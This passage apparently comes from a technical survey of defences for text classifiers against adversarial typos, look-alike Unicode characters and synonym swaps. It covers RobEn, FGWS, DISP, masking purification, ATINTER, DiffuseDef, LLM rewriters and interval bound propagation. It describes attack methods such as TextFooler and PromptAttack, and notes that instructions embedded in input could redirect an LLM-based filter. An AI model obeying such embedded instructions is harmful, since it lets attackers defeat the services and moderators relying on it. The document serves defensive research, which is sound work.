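Pass-through and the neutral word have nearly the same error rate, so the seven-point gap between them is good evidence that sensitivity matters. The gap between the neutral word and the background model is only two points, but it is in the same direction for the three other classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues tested, which take whole words, characters or both as input.

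Replacing unknown words with a neutral word also lowers accuracy on clean text. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.3% on film reviews, and from 89.0% to 84.0% on 200 sentence pairs in paraphrase detection, where BERT judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The filter had replaced correctly spelt names with "a", and names often distinguish one news sentence from another. Pass-through did not lower accuracy on clean pairs, and it scored 84.5% under one edit and 81.5% under two. The neutral word scored 82.5% in both cases, and undefended BERT scored 60.0% and 31.0%. Pass-through therefore looks like the better choice for a task that depends on names.

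### One code for similar spellings

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested a stronger attack than one or two typos per sentence. The attacker could make one inner-letter edit in every word, which allows more than 431 million versions of "the movie was miserable". Against this attack, BERT with the neutral-word recogniser averaged only 35.3% accuracy on six language tasks.

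Their own method, RobEn, doesn't try to find the original word. It gives words with similar spellings the same code and trains the classifier on the codes:

1. Take the 100,000 most common English words and link any two that share a typo. "At" and "aunt" get a link because both can become "aut".
2. Group linked words into clusters.
3. Use the most frequent word in each cluster as the code for all its members.
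4. Give each typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. Replace strings that resemble no known word with BERT's mask token.

The simplest version puts every chain of linked words into one cluster. An attacker can then never move a known word to a different code, but words such as "at" and "about" end up in the same cluster through intermediate links, although they share no typo themselves. The second version allows some typos to change the code in return for keeping more words apart. It balances two quantities:

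$$\mathrm{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lvert B(w_i)\rvert, \qquad \mathrm{Fid} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the relative frequency of word $w_i$, and $\lvert B(w_i)\rvert$ is the number of codes that the word and its typos can receive. Stability is highest when every word has only one code. The vector $v_i$ has a 1 in the slot for $w_i$ and 0s elsewhere, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in the cluster containing $w_i$. Fidelity falls as the distance between $v_i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ grows.

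Merging a rare word with a common one reduces fidelity only slightly. If a cluster contains two words with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is (0.9, 0.1) and the penalty is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. If both have a frequency of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. The program starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most improves $\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$, until no merger improves it. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which gave the highest accuracy under attack on held-out film reviews.

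Because so many typos lead to the same code, a program can check every possible encoding of a sentence. For 66% of the film-review sentences, all the millions of edited versions produced exactly one. RobEn's accuracy under attack is therefore exact for this perturbation set, whereas the figures for the other systems come from a limited search and are upper bounds. These are averages over the six tasks:

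| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a typo allowed in every word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| BERT with word recogniser | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| RobEn, whole chains | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, balanced clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% |

RobEn loses about 10 points of clean accuracy and then hardly anything under attack. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many texts come from attackers. If a share $p$ of texts is attacked and all errors are equally costly, RobEn with balanced clusters beats undefended BERT when

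$$76.1(1-p) + 71.3p > 86.2(1-p) + 6.6p$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 13.5%. A spam filter might face that many attacks, but a service that sorts customer reviews probably wouldn't.

The loss of accuracy also depends on which edits the encoding has to cover. RobEn's accuracy under attack was 81.4% when the attacker could only reorder inner letters. Few words have to share a code in this case, because two words share a jumbled form only if they have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters. The guarantee doesn't cover edits outside the chosen set, such as a changed first letter or a space in the middle of a word.

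### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some disguises change the character codes and leave the text looking the same. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, has different codes for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks identical to it. It also has characters with no width, which readers can't see. Swapping in a lookalike letter or inserting an invisible character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

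Unicode normalisation merges some alternative codes for the same character. As *Data interference* (2025) explains, it covers sequences that should always look the same, such as an "é" stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. It also covers variants of the same abstract character that look different. It does not merge Latin and Cyrillic letters, which Unicode treats as different characters, so a filter needs a separate table of look-alikes.

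Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested such cleaning on nine detectors of machine-written text. Their filter deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs and normalises the Unicode. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. Inserting zero-width characters into human texts raised that rate to 98.5% for one detector, and cleaning brought it back to 1.0%. The filter restored 97% of these documents exactly. After look-alike substitutions, cleaning brought the detectors' detection rates back to between 86% and 104% of normal.

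A bigger table did more harm without improving detection. Unicode's full list of 1,861 look-alikes for ASCII characters replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the small table. But it caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more clean human texts, while the small table had no such effect on any of them. The full list altered 15% of clean documents, partly because it merges characters that are distinct in ordinary English. For example, it can turn a capital "I" into a lowercase "l".

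*DeBERTa-ConPara* tested whether a developer should normalise the training texts, the texts to be classified, or both. The table gives the share of machine-written texts its detector caught on a benchmark with twelve kinds of attack, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Raw texts in use | Normalised texts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw texts | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Trained on normalised texts | 79.5% | 94.5% |

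Normalising the training data turned 35.4% of the benchmark's training texts into exact copies of unattacked ones, so the detector lost its examples of disguised text and had no protection when its inputs were not normalised too. Training on raw text and normalising each input before classification worked best, but only by about two points over normalising at both stages. The improvement came entirely from attacks that used look-alike or zero-width characters.

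### Meta's deobfuscation pipeline

Bhalerao and colleagues combined several of these repairs to detect "engagement bait", posts that ask for likes, comments or shares. One rule removes the separators from words whose letters alternate with spaces or a repeated symbol, so "l-i-k-e" becomes "like". Another replaces look-alike symbols with the intended letters, including 38 combinations of symbols that together look like one letter.

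For the remaining misspellings, they built word embeddings from spelling. The system compares a word with a few hundred reference words, using

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\min(\text{length of } a,\ \text{length of } b)}{\text{number of edits between } a \text{ and } b}$$

"Share" and "sharr" differ by one edit, so their similarity is 5. An exact match scores twice the length of the word. A small neural network turns these similarities into an embedding. One typo changes the similarities only slightly, so it should change the embedding only slightly too.

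In the test, a program applied a randomly chosen disguise to every word longer than two characters. Bhalerao and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random engagement-bait post above a random ordinary one. FastText, an older method, builds word embeddings from fragments of words.

| Classifier | AUC, original posts | AUC, disguised posts |
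|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with both rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText trained partly on disguised posts | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText with both rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| Spelling-based embeddings with both rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The two rules did not reduce performance on original posts, and they helped FastText far more than training on disguised posts did. The spelling-based embeddings lost the least performance when posts were disguised but started from a lower level, so FastText with the rules was still the better classifier. The disguises were random, and the researchers had designed the rules for five of the ten types in the test, so a determined attacker would probably do more damage.

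### Names, slang, numbers and newer models

A filter can't always tell an unusual word from a damaged one. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words that are one letter away from "like", among them "bike", "lime" and "Mike". Many people also use some of the disguises on their list, such as "Pls likee", when they aren't hiding anything. A corrector can also mistake dialect spellings for damaged words if its training text doesn't contain them. The overall AUC would not show whether the filter makes more mistakes on posts by people who write this way. Bhalerao and colleagues also warn that some people disguise their words to escape surveillance in repressive regimes, and a filter would remove that protection too.

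Similarly, a look-alike table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a name correctly written in Cyrillic. The normalisation tests described above used English text. Disguises also differ between languages. *PHISH in MESH* (2025) studies Korean text in which writers replace letters with similar-sounding ones, and warns that a detector trained on one kind of disguise may overfit to it.

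In language models that read word pieces, a typo can split a familiar token into unfamiliar ones. *TokSuite* (2025) found that models whose tokenizers keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to this. The damage varies widely between tests. In *LiteToken* (2026), disturbing a single token lowered the performance of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models by only 1.8% at 8 billion parameters and 1.0% at 32 billion. Removing rarely used tokens from their vocabulary reduced these losses to 0.8% and 0.3%.

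In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a random typo into 10% of the words. On yes/no questions about a passage, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy. When the typos came from hitting neighbouring keys, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four reasoning tasks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on.

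Correction was unreliable in these experiments. On the yes/no questions, a spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos but slightly lowered accuracy on words with swapped letters, which it often replaced with the wrong word. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model repaired its own input, accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. A purpose-built filter found damaged words fairly well but restored only 67% to 70% of them correctly, and it didn't reliably improve accuracy in any of eight tests. Giving the models the original tokens fully restored their accuracy, so the difficulty was in recovering the words.

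Numbers were the worst case. If a typo changes "14" to "41", the result is still a valid number, so a dictionary can't reveal the error. On arithmetic problems that the models had first solved, 77% of the answers became wrong when a typo changed a number, compared with 33% when it changed only words. The tests used random typos on reasoning tasks, so the results don't show how well a recogniser trained on film reviews would protect a large model used as a sentiment classifier. They do suggest that a filter is riskier where the answer depends on one exact word or number.

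Spelling checkers are also ineffective against attacks that replace whole words, as *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) notes. If an attacker replaces "dull" with "flat", there is no misspelling to correct.

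## Detecting and rewriting substituted words

To catch correctly spelt substitutes, as in "A flat film with a graceless plot", a program has to judge whether each word suits its context, or whether people writing this kind of text would normally choose it. In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested a spell checker on film-review sentences from SST2. The checker flagged 94% of words with an inserted letter but only 16% of words replaced with a near neighbour in an embedding space.

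A service can flag text that appears to contain substituted words, then reject it or pass it to a human moderator. It can instead replace the suspicious words and classify the repaired text. It can also rewrite every incoming text, without having to detect which ones an attacker has edited.

### Restoring single words

DISP, a system by Zhou and colleagues, uses two models built on BERT, a discriminator and an estimator. The discriminator uses context to classify each token as changed or unchanged. It learns from texts in which a program has misspelt or replaced random tokens, with fresh changes in every pass through the data. The estimator masks each flagged token and uses the two tokens on either side to predict the embedding of the missing word. DISP then fills the gap with the known word whose embedding is closest to the prediction.

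The estimator predicts an embedding because the classifier rarely needs the exact original word. In one example, DISP replaced the misspelt "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier still classified the review correctly. But four neighbouring tokens may provide very little information about the missing word. In the review "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the last word with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

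The researchers made 50 altered copies of each text and used one that changed the classifier's prediction, if there was one. This is a much weaker attack than a greedy search. On SST2, near-neighbour swaps lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 65.6%. The spell checker raised it to 70.0% and DISP to 77.8%, and DISP did not reduce accuracy on clean text.

That leaves a gap of 14.5 points between edited and unedited text. To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues replaced each flagged token with the original instead of the estimator's guess, which raised accuracy only to 79.2%. Wrong guesses therefore account for about 1.4 points of the gap, and swaps that the discriminator missed account for the other 13. Detection was even harder in the long reviews of IMDB, where the discriminator found 21% of the near-neighbour swaps and only 20% of the tokens it flagged were really swaps.

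### Rare words as a warning sign

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler clue. Attack programs tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When a genetic algorithm attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the words it replaced typically occurred about 665 times in the training data, while the substitutes occurred about 55 times, even excluding those that never occurred.

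The gap in word frequency was just as clear when a program replaced random words with random synonyms, so the attacker's search does not cause it. Most words in a text are common, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer. This clue should therefore work against many attack programs, but an honest reviewer with a large vocabulary produces the same pattern.

The detector by Mozes and colleagues, FGWS, works as follows:

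1. Mark every word that is rarer in the training data than a chosen threshold.
2. For each marked word, list its dictionary synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings. Replace the word with the most frequent of these, if that is more frequent than the word itself.
3. Classify both versions of the text. Flag the text if the replacements have made the classifier much less confident in its first answer.

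If $X$ is the text as it arrived, $X'$ the version with common words and $y$ the class predicted for $X$, the condition for a flag is

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

where $f(X)_y$ is the probability of class $y$. Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unedited texts in a validation set.

For example, RoBERTa correctly classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive. The PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", which raised RoBERTa's probability for the negative class to 56.3%. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the probability fell to 0.1%. This drop of about 56 percentage points is a clear sign of an attack.

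On IMDB, FGWS flagged 76.4% of the reviews that PWWS had successfully edited and 9.3% of unedited ones. DISP flagged 66.2% and 9.4%. On the shorter texts of SST2, both systems flagged only 57% of the genetic algorithm's successful edits. In all these tests, the attacker edited the texts to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

A developer can also use FGWS to restore words and keep the classifier's answer for the version with common words. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB reviews edited by PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%. On unedited texts, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST2. The added delay should be small, since the replacements are table lookups and the classifier runs at most twice.

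An attacker who knows about FGWS can choose substitutes that are as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made attacks substantially weaker because it left fewer words to choose from. They left open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeeded.

### When few texts come from attackers

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of edited texts and wrongly flags 5% of unedited ones. If a service receives 10,000 reviews and attackers have edited 1% of them, the detector flags 95 of the 100 edited reviews and 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of flags that are correct is

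$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%$$

A service that rejected every flagged review would reject about five unedited reviews for each adversarially edited one. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of unedited reviews.

Papers on detectors usually report results on test sets in which half of the texts are edited, which hides how often flags would be wrong when edits are rare. At the true and false positive rates that FGWS achieved against PWWS on IMDB, 89% of its flags are correct in a balanced set, but only about 8% are correct if 1% of reviews are edited.

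A false alarm does less harm if the service repairs the text instead of rejecting it, because the repair matters only when it changes the label. FGWS flagged 9.3% of unedited IMDB reviews, but classifying its altered versions lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is an argument for rewriting every text and dropping detection.

### Masking and refilling at random

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed such a method from image classification. There, a developer adds random noise to a picture and has a generative model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. Researchers call this purification. For text, masks take the place of noise:

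1. Make ten copies of the text.
2. In each copy, mask some tokens at random and insert extra masks at random positions.
3. Have BERT fill in all the masks.
4. Classify each refilled copy and average the ten sets of probabilities.

The procedure has no step for detecting swapped words. If each copy has 30% of its tokens masked, each swap survives in about 70% of the copies. But if an attack depends on five swaps together, all five survive in only $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of the copies, or slightly more if BERT sometimes fills a mask with the attacker's word. The paper's examples fit this account, since the refilled reviews still contain many of the attacker's words and are often ungrammatical, yet the classifier labels them correctly.

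One BERT model does both the refilling and the classifying. Li and colleagues trained it to classify both complete and masked texts, and to restore the masked tokens. They then added perturbations to the embeddings of the masked text, much as FreeLB does, and trained the model to recover the original from these too. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classify}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refill}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{recover}}$$

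where the last term covers recovery from perturbed embeddings. The method therefore includes adversarial training. These are the accuracies for BERT, with the number of replacements that the attacker could try for each word:

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary BERT | With purification |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, no attack | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| IMDB, TextFooler, 12 replacements | 20.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDB, TextFooler, 50 replacements | 2.8% | 51.0% |
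| IMDB, BERT-Attack, 48 replacements | 3.2% | 44.5% |
| AG News, no attack | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| AG News, TextFooler, 12 replacements | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| AG News, TextFooler, 50 replacements | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack, 48 replacements | 14.1% | 22.5% |

Accuracy drops sharply when the attacker can try more replacements, though some of the additional errors may come from edits that changed the meaning. The gains are smaller on AG News, perhaps because a short news item gives BERT less context for refilling. The attack rules were also looser for AG News, requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.5, compared with 0.7 on IMDB.

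Most of the benefit comes from using many copies. Li and colleagues tested parts of the method on 100 IMDB reviews against TextFooler with 12 replacements per word. Undefended BERT was 10% accurate under attack. Purifying a single copy raised accuracy to 20%, or only 11% without the inserted masks. Using multiple copies raised it to 72%, even though the classifier and the refilling model had no special training. Training them jointly brought it to 76%, a gain within the margin of error for so few texts, and adversarial training brought it to 86%. Accuracy on clean text fell to 87% with a single copy but stayed at 94% with averaging.

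With ten copies, BERT has to run ten times per text to refill the masks and ten more times to classify the results. A graphics processor can handle the copies in parallel, so the delay grows less than the computation.

### Voting and hidden scores

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) use 11 copies of the text with 30% of the tokens masked, and separate models for refilling and classifying. They train the refilling model further on texts from the task so that it matches their style, and they do not use adversarial training. They also compare three ways to combine the 11 answers. The first averages the probabilities from all the copies, as Li and colleagues do. The second scores each class by its share of the votes, so if eight copies are classified as negative and three as positive, "negative" scores 0.73. The third gives the winning class a score of 1 and every other class 0.

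On AG News, clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the undefended classifier's 95.9% under all three rules, but accuracy under attack varied greatly. DeepWordBug, in the last column, attacks by misspelling words.

| Score returned | TextFooler, 12 replacements | TextFooler, 50 replacements | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Average probability | 63.9% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
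| Share of votes | 76.3% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| 1 for the winner | 85.8% | 84.0% | 87.8% |

The last two rules always choose the same label, the one with the most votes, so switching from one to the other cannot correct any errors. The switch raises accuracy under TextFooler with 50 replacements from 69.3% to 84.0% only because the attacker learns less from the scores. A score fixed at 1 doesn't change until the label flips, so TextFooler can't use it to guide its search. The classifier may still get the same edited texts wrong, but TextFooler no longer finds them. An attack that needs only labels might do better, so the 53.5% for averaged probabilities is the more cautious estimate of what refilling achieves.

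Random masking also allows a mathematical guarantee for small numbers of changed words, and other defences build on it.

### A trained rewriter

Random masking hides ordinary words as well as the attacker's. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to undo the edits. Their system, ATINTER, is a version of T5, a language model that generates one text from another. To make training data, they used TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier on every training text and recorded each step.

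ATINTER would learn to turn both the attack's final version, "A flat film with a graceless plot", and the intermediate version, "A flat film with a clumsy plot", back into the original. It would also learn to return the original unchanged, which protects accuracy on clean text. The classifier needs no retraining.

Gupta and colleagues report 100% minus the attack success rate, so the figures in this table exclude texts the classifier misclassified before the attack. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI.

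| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Texts that withstood TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.8% → 24.0% |
| Film-review sentences | 84.2% → 84.3% | 10.7% → 21.1% |
| MNLI | 83.5% → 83.0% | 1.1% → 16.1% |
| AG News | 94.9% → 94.7% | 18.2% → 73.0% |

ATINTER hardly affects unedited text, but TextFooler still fools the classifier on about three in four SST2 texts. Against BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, ATINTER raised the share of SST2 texts that withstood the attack only from 33.9% to 34.2%. A rewriter trained on one program's edits may therefore fail to recognise another's.

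Gupta and colleagues also tried the SST2 rewriter with other classifiers. It protected a RoBERTa classifier for the same task as well as it protected BERT. Placed in front of an AG News classifier, it raised the share of texts that withstood TextFooler from 18.2% to 30.8%, but a rewriter trained on news reached 73.0%.

Larger rewriters did better. The average share of SST2 texts that withstood attack, across five attacks, rose from 21.9% with 60 million parameters to 45.9% with 3 billion. But larger models take longer to run. Even the standard version, with 220 million parameters, had a delay of 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains only the classifier's last layer.

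### Removing noise from hidden vectors

A rewriter has to choose specific words, and a wrong choice can mislead the classifier. DiffuseDef, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), corrects the vectors that BERT computes from the words instead of changing the words themselves. It uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, in which a model learns to remove noise step by step.

Training has two stages. The developer first trains BERT with a method such as FreeLB++ and then freezes it. Next, the developer adds random noise to the vectors from BERT's last layer and trains one additional layer to predict that noise. If $h$ is the matrix of vectors for a text and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

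$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, h + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ starts just below 1 and falls as $t$ grows, so later steps contain more noise. The additional layer receives $h_t$ and $t$ and learns to output $\varepsilon$.

BERT processes each incoming text once. The program makes ten copies of the resulting vectors and adds one step of noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The additional layer then removes noise in five steps, and the classifier receives the average of the ten results. The program removes more noise than it added, on the assumption that an attacker's edits displace the vectors in much the same way as noise.

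Li and colleagues tested DiffuseDef under the rules of the 2021 benchmark, on 1,000 texts per dataset. On AG News, it raised the accuracy of a FreeLB++ classifier from 54.7% to 84.5% under TextFooler and from 44.6% to 84.6% under BERT-Attack. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 44.2% to 82.1%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. They also tested ATINTER, a trained rewriter, which scored 68.0% under TextFooler on AG News but only 25.0% on IMDB, so it seems to work poorly on long reviews.

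DiffuseDef also needs less computation than refilling. Ten copies and five steps require 50 passes through the one added layer. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so if the added layer is similar in size to one of these, the extra work equals about four runs of BERT.

Some of DiffuseDef's benefit may come from confusing the attacker. The defence draws new noise for every query, so the scores vary slightly even for the same text, and TextFooler's ranking of words depends on small differences between scores. The results do not show how much of the improvement comes from this and how much from better vectors. Diffusion-based defences for text classifiers are also still uncommon. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts only three.

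### Rewriting by large language models

A large language model can rewrite a text without special training. Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) wrote a prompt for this in *Large Language Model Sentinel* and called the system LLAMOS. The prompt describes the classification task and states that the text may contain an attack. It also includes instructions to keep the meaning, leave natural sentences unchanged and alter as few characters as possible. A second language model then classifies the result.

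PromptAttack, the attack used in the tests, also relies on a language model, which is prompted to make nine kinds of small edits, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and meaningless additions. On SST2, GPT-3.5 classified 97.7% of unedited sentences correctly and 43.0% of edited ones. After LLAMOS rewrote the edited sentences, accuracy rose to 82.5%. It was 96.1% for sentences with typos and 85.0% for those with synonyms, so swapped words were again harder to repair than misspellings.

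Some failures were easy to fix. The attacker had made the classifier label "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie" as negative by adding a sad-face emoticon, which LLAMOS left in place. When Lin and colleagues described this kind of edit in a further prompt, accuracy on sentences with such additions rose from 89.1% to 97.7%. A developer can thus respond to a new attack by changing a prompt, without retraining any model, but has to know about the attack first.

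ExplainableGuard, by Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), uses DeepSeek's reasoning model to check the characters, words, structure and meaning of a text in turn. The model then flags whether the text contains an attack and returns a cleaned version with a written explanation of the changes. On SST2, ExplainableGuard reduced PromptAttack's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 56.0% to 40.9%, while LLAMOS reduced it to 23.8%. On IMDB, ExplainableGuard reduced the rate from 38.7% to 30.1%.

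The explanations were more useful when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 72.5% of 40 cases, at least one of two raters said they would trust the system in use, compared with 42.5% without that reasoning. The defence had worked in all 40 cases, so the ratings don't show whether an explanation would help a moderator notice a bad rewrite.

Guan and colleagues call the system's processing time prohibitive for services that must handle many texts at once, and recommend it for offline analysis or a small number of critical texts. Neither paper reports how accurately the classifier labels unedited texts after the language model has rewritten them. This matters because, in the tests on random typos, a Llama model that repaired its own input did far more harm than the typos. The target models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

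### Rewrites that change the label

Rewriting words can also change the classifier's prediction. DISP changed the misspelt "funtny" to "silly" in a favourable review, and the classifier then labelled the review negative. Such errors seem rare, since ATINTER, MaskPure and DiffuseDef each lowered average clean accuracy by half a point or less in the tests above. But accuracy can fall further on unusual texts, such as reviews that praise a film in ironic terms, without much effect on the average.

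Large language models introduce a different risk, because they can rewrite a sentence to match the meaning they infer. In one of ExplainableGuard's successful cases, an IMDB review described a sad and touching film and ended "I hate the movie". The system changed "hate" to "love", on the grounds that "hate" contradicted the rest of the review. The attacker had inserted "hate", so the change recovered the original. The same change would have reversed the opinion of a genuine reviewer who admired the acting but hated the film.

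In the opposite case, LLAMOS kept the "not" that an attacker had inserted in "it's not a charming and often affecting journey". Lin and colleagues count this as a failure because the classifier labeled the edited sentence negative and the original label was positive. Yet a human reader would also call the edited sentence negative, so by definition the edit was not adversarial and LLAMOS had nothing to undo. A filter that deleted the "not" would have scored better on the test but served real users worse.

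LLAMOS prompts a language model to modify attacked sentences so that the classifier gives the correct label. The model isn't given that label, so it has to infer it. If it can do this reliably, the service could use it as the classifier. Otherwise, its mistakes will end up in the rewritten text.

### Attacks on the rewriter

A rewriter is also a neural network, so an attacker can look for inputs it handles badly. Gupta and colleagues expect this to be difficult with ATINTER because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores, not the rewriter's. They did not test such an attack, and they advise developers to check for one.

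The attacker may not need the rewriter's scores. TextFooler can treat the rewriter and the classifier as one system, submit a text and observe the final probability. It keeps a word swap that survives rewriting and lowers that probability. With ATINTER in place, TextFooler still succeeded against 76% of SST2 texts, although it needed 137 queries per text instead of 95.

Over five rounds, Lin and colleagues had a language model attack sentences that LLAMOS had already cleaned, then had LLAMOS clean them again. Accuracy was 28–56% after each attack and 84–96% after each cleaning. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a real service, where the filter acts last, but they are optimistic because the attacker did not test its edits against the filter when choosing them.

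A filter based on a language model also reads any instructions in the text. An attacker could add a sentence telling the filter to return the text unchanged or to reverse its opinion. ExplainableGuard prompts the model to look for embedded commands, but none of PromptAttack's nine kinds of edit includes them, so the published results do not measure how well this works.

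## Defences with a provable guarantee

Nearly all the figures for accuracy under attack so far are upper bounds, because the search may have missed a harmful edit.

A certified defence proves, for some texts, that no edit in a stated set can change the classifier's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which this proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against the worst edits in the set. If certified accuracy is 60% and accuracy under an attack using those edits is 70%, the true worst-case accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

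### Edits that a search missed

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much the results of a search for adversarial edits can differ from those of a complete check. They trained small convolutional networks on film-review sentences from SST and allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 such versions, and the longest sentences have up to 1.4 million. The researchers attacked each classifier with HotFlip, then ran the classifier on every version of every sentence.

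| Training method | No attack | HotFlip | Every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training used edits found by HotFlip, and HotFlip rarely fools the resulting classifier. But for about two-thirds of the sentences on which HotFlip failed, some other combination of typos fooled the classifier. In the sentence above, for example, HotFlip found no edit that changed the label, but the complete check found that changing "seen" to "sern" switched it from negative to positive.

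The gap was much smaller for synonym swaps, which produced at most 5,136 versions of a sentence. With up to three swaps, the adversarially trained classifier scored 76.8% against the HotFlip attack and 74.6% when every version was checked. Longer texts have too many versions to check one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

### Interval bound propagation

The classifier in the last row of the table was trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied IBP to text in the same year. For each number the network computes, IBP finds a range that must contain that number for every edited version of the text.

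The procedure of Jia and colleagues starts with the embeddings. If $S$ is the synonym set of a word, including the word itself, and $v_{w,j}$ is the $j$th number in the embedding of word $w$, the range for that number is

$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in S} v_{w,j}, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} v_{w,j}$$

Together, these ranges form a box that encloses the whole synonym set. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that for "dull" and its synonyms $x_1$ lies in [0.2, 0.6] and $x_2$ in [−0.1, 0.3]. A unit in the first layer computes $2x_1 - x_2$. Its output is lowest when $x_1$ is lowest and $x_2$ is highest, and highest in the opposite case:

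$$2(0.2) - 0.3 = 0.1, \qquad 2(0.6) - (-0.1) = 1.3$$

The output therefore lies in [0.1, 1.3] whichever synonym the attacker picks. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no combination of synonyms can change the label.

The intervals are usually wider than they need to be. If the set contains two words, with embeddings (0.2, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.3), the unit can only output 0.5 or 0.9. The interval is wider because the box also has corners that match no word. Later layers widen the intervals further because IBP treats every interval as independent. If two units both compute $2x_1 - x_2$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1.2 to 1.2. A failed proof may therefore mean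 only that the bounds are too loose.

For this reason, Jia and colleagues train the network to have tight bounds. Let $U$ be the loss when the correct class gets its lowest possible score and the others get their highest. The training loss is

$$(1-\kappa)\, L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, U(\theta, x, y)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. If $A(x)$ is the edited text that an attack program finds, the three losses are in a fixed order:

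$$L(\theta, A(x), y) \;\leq\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\leq\; U(\theta, x, y)$$

Adversarial training lowers only the loss on the left, while IBP training lowers the one on the right, which the worst case can't exceed.

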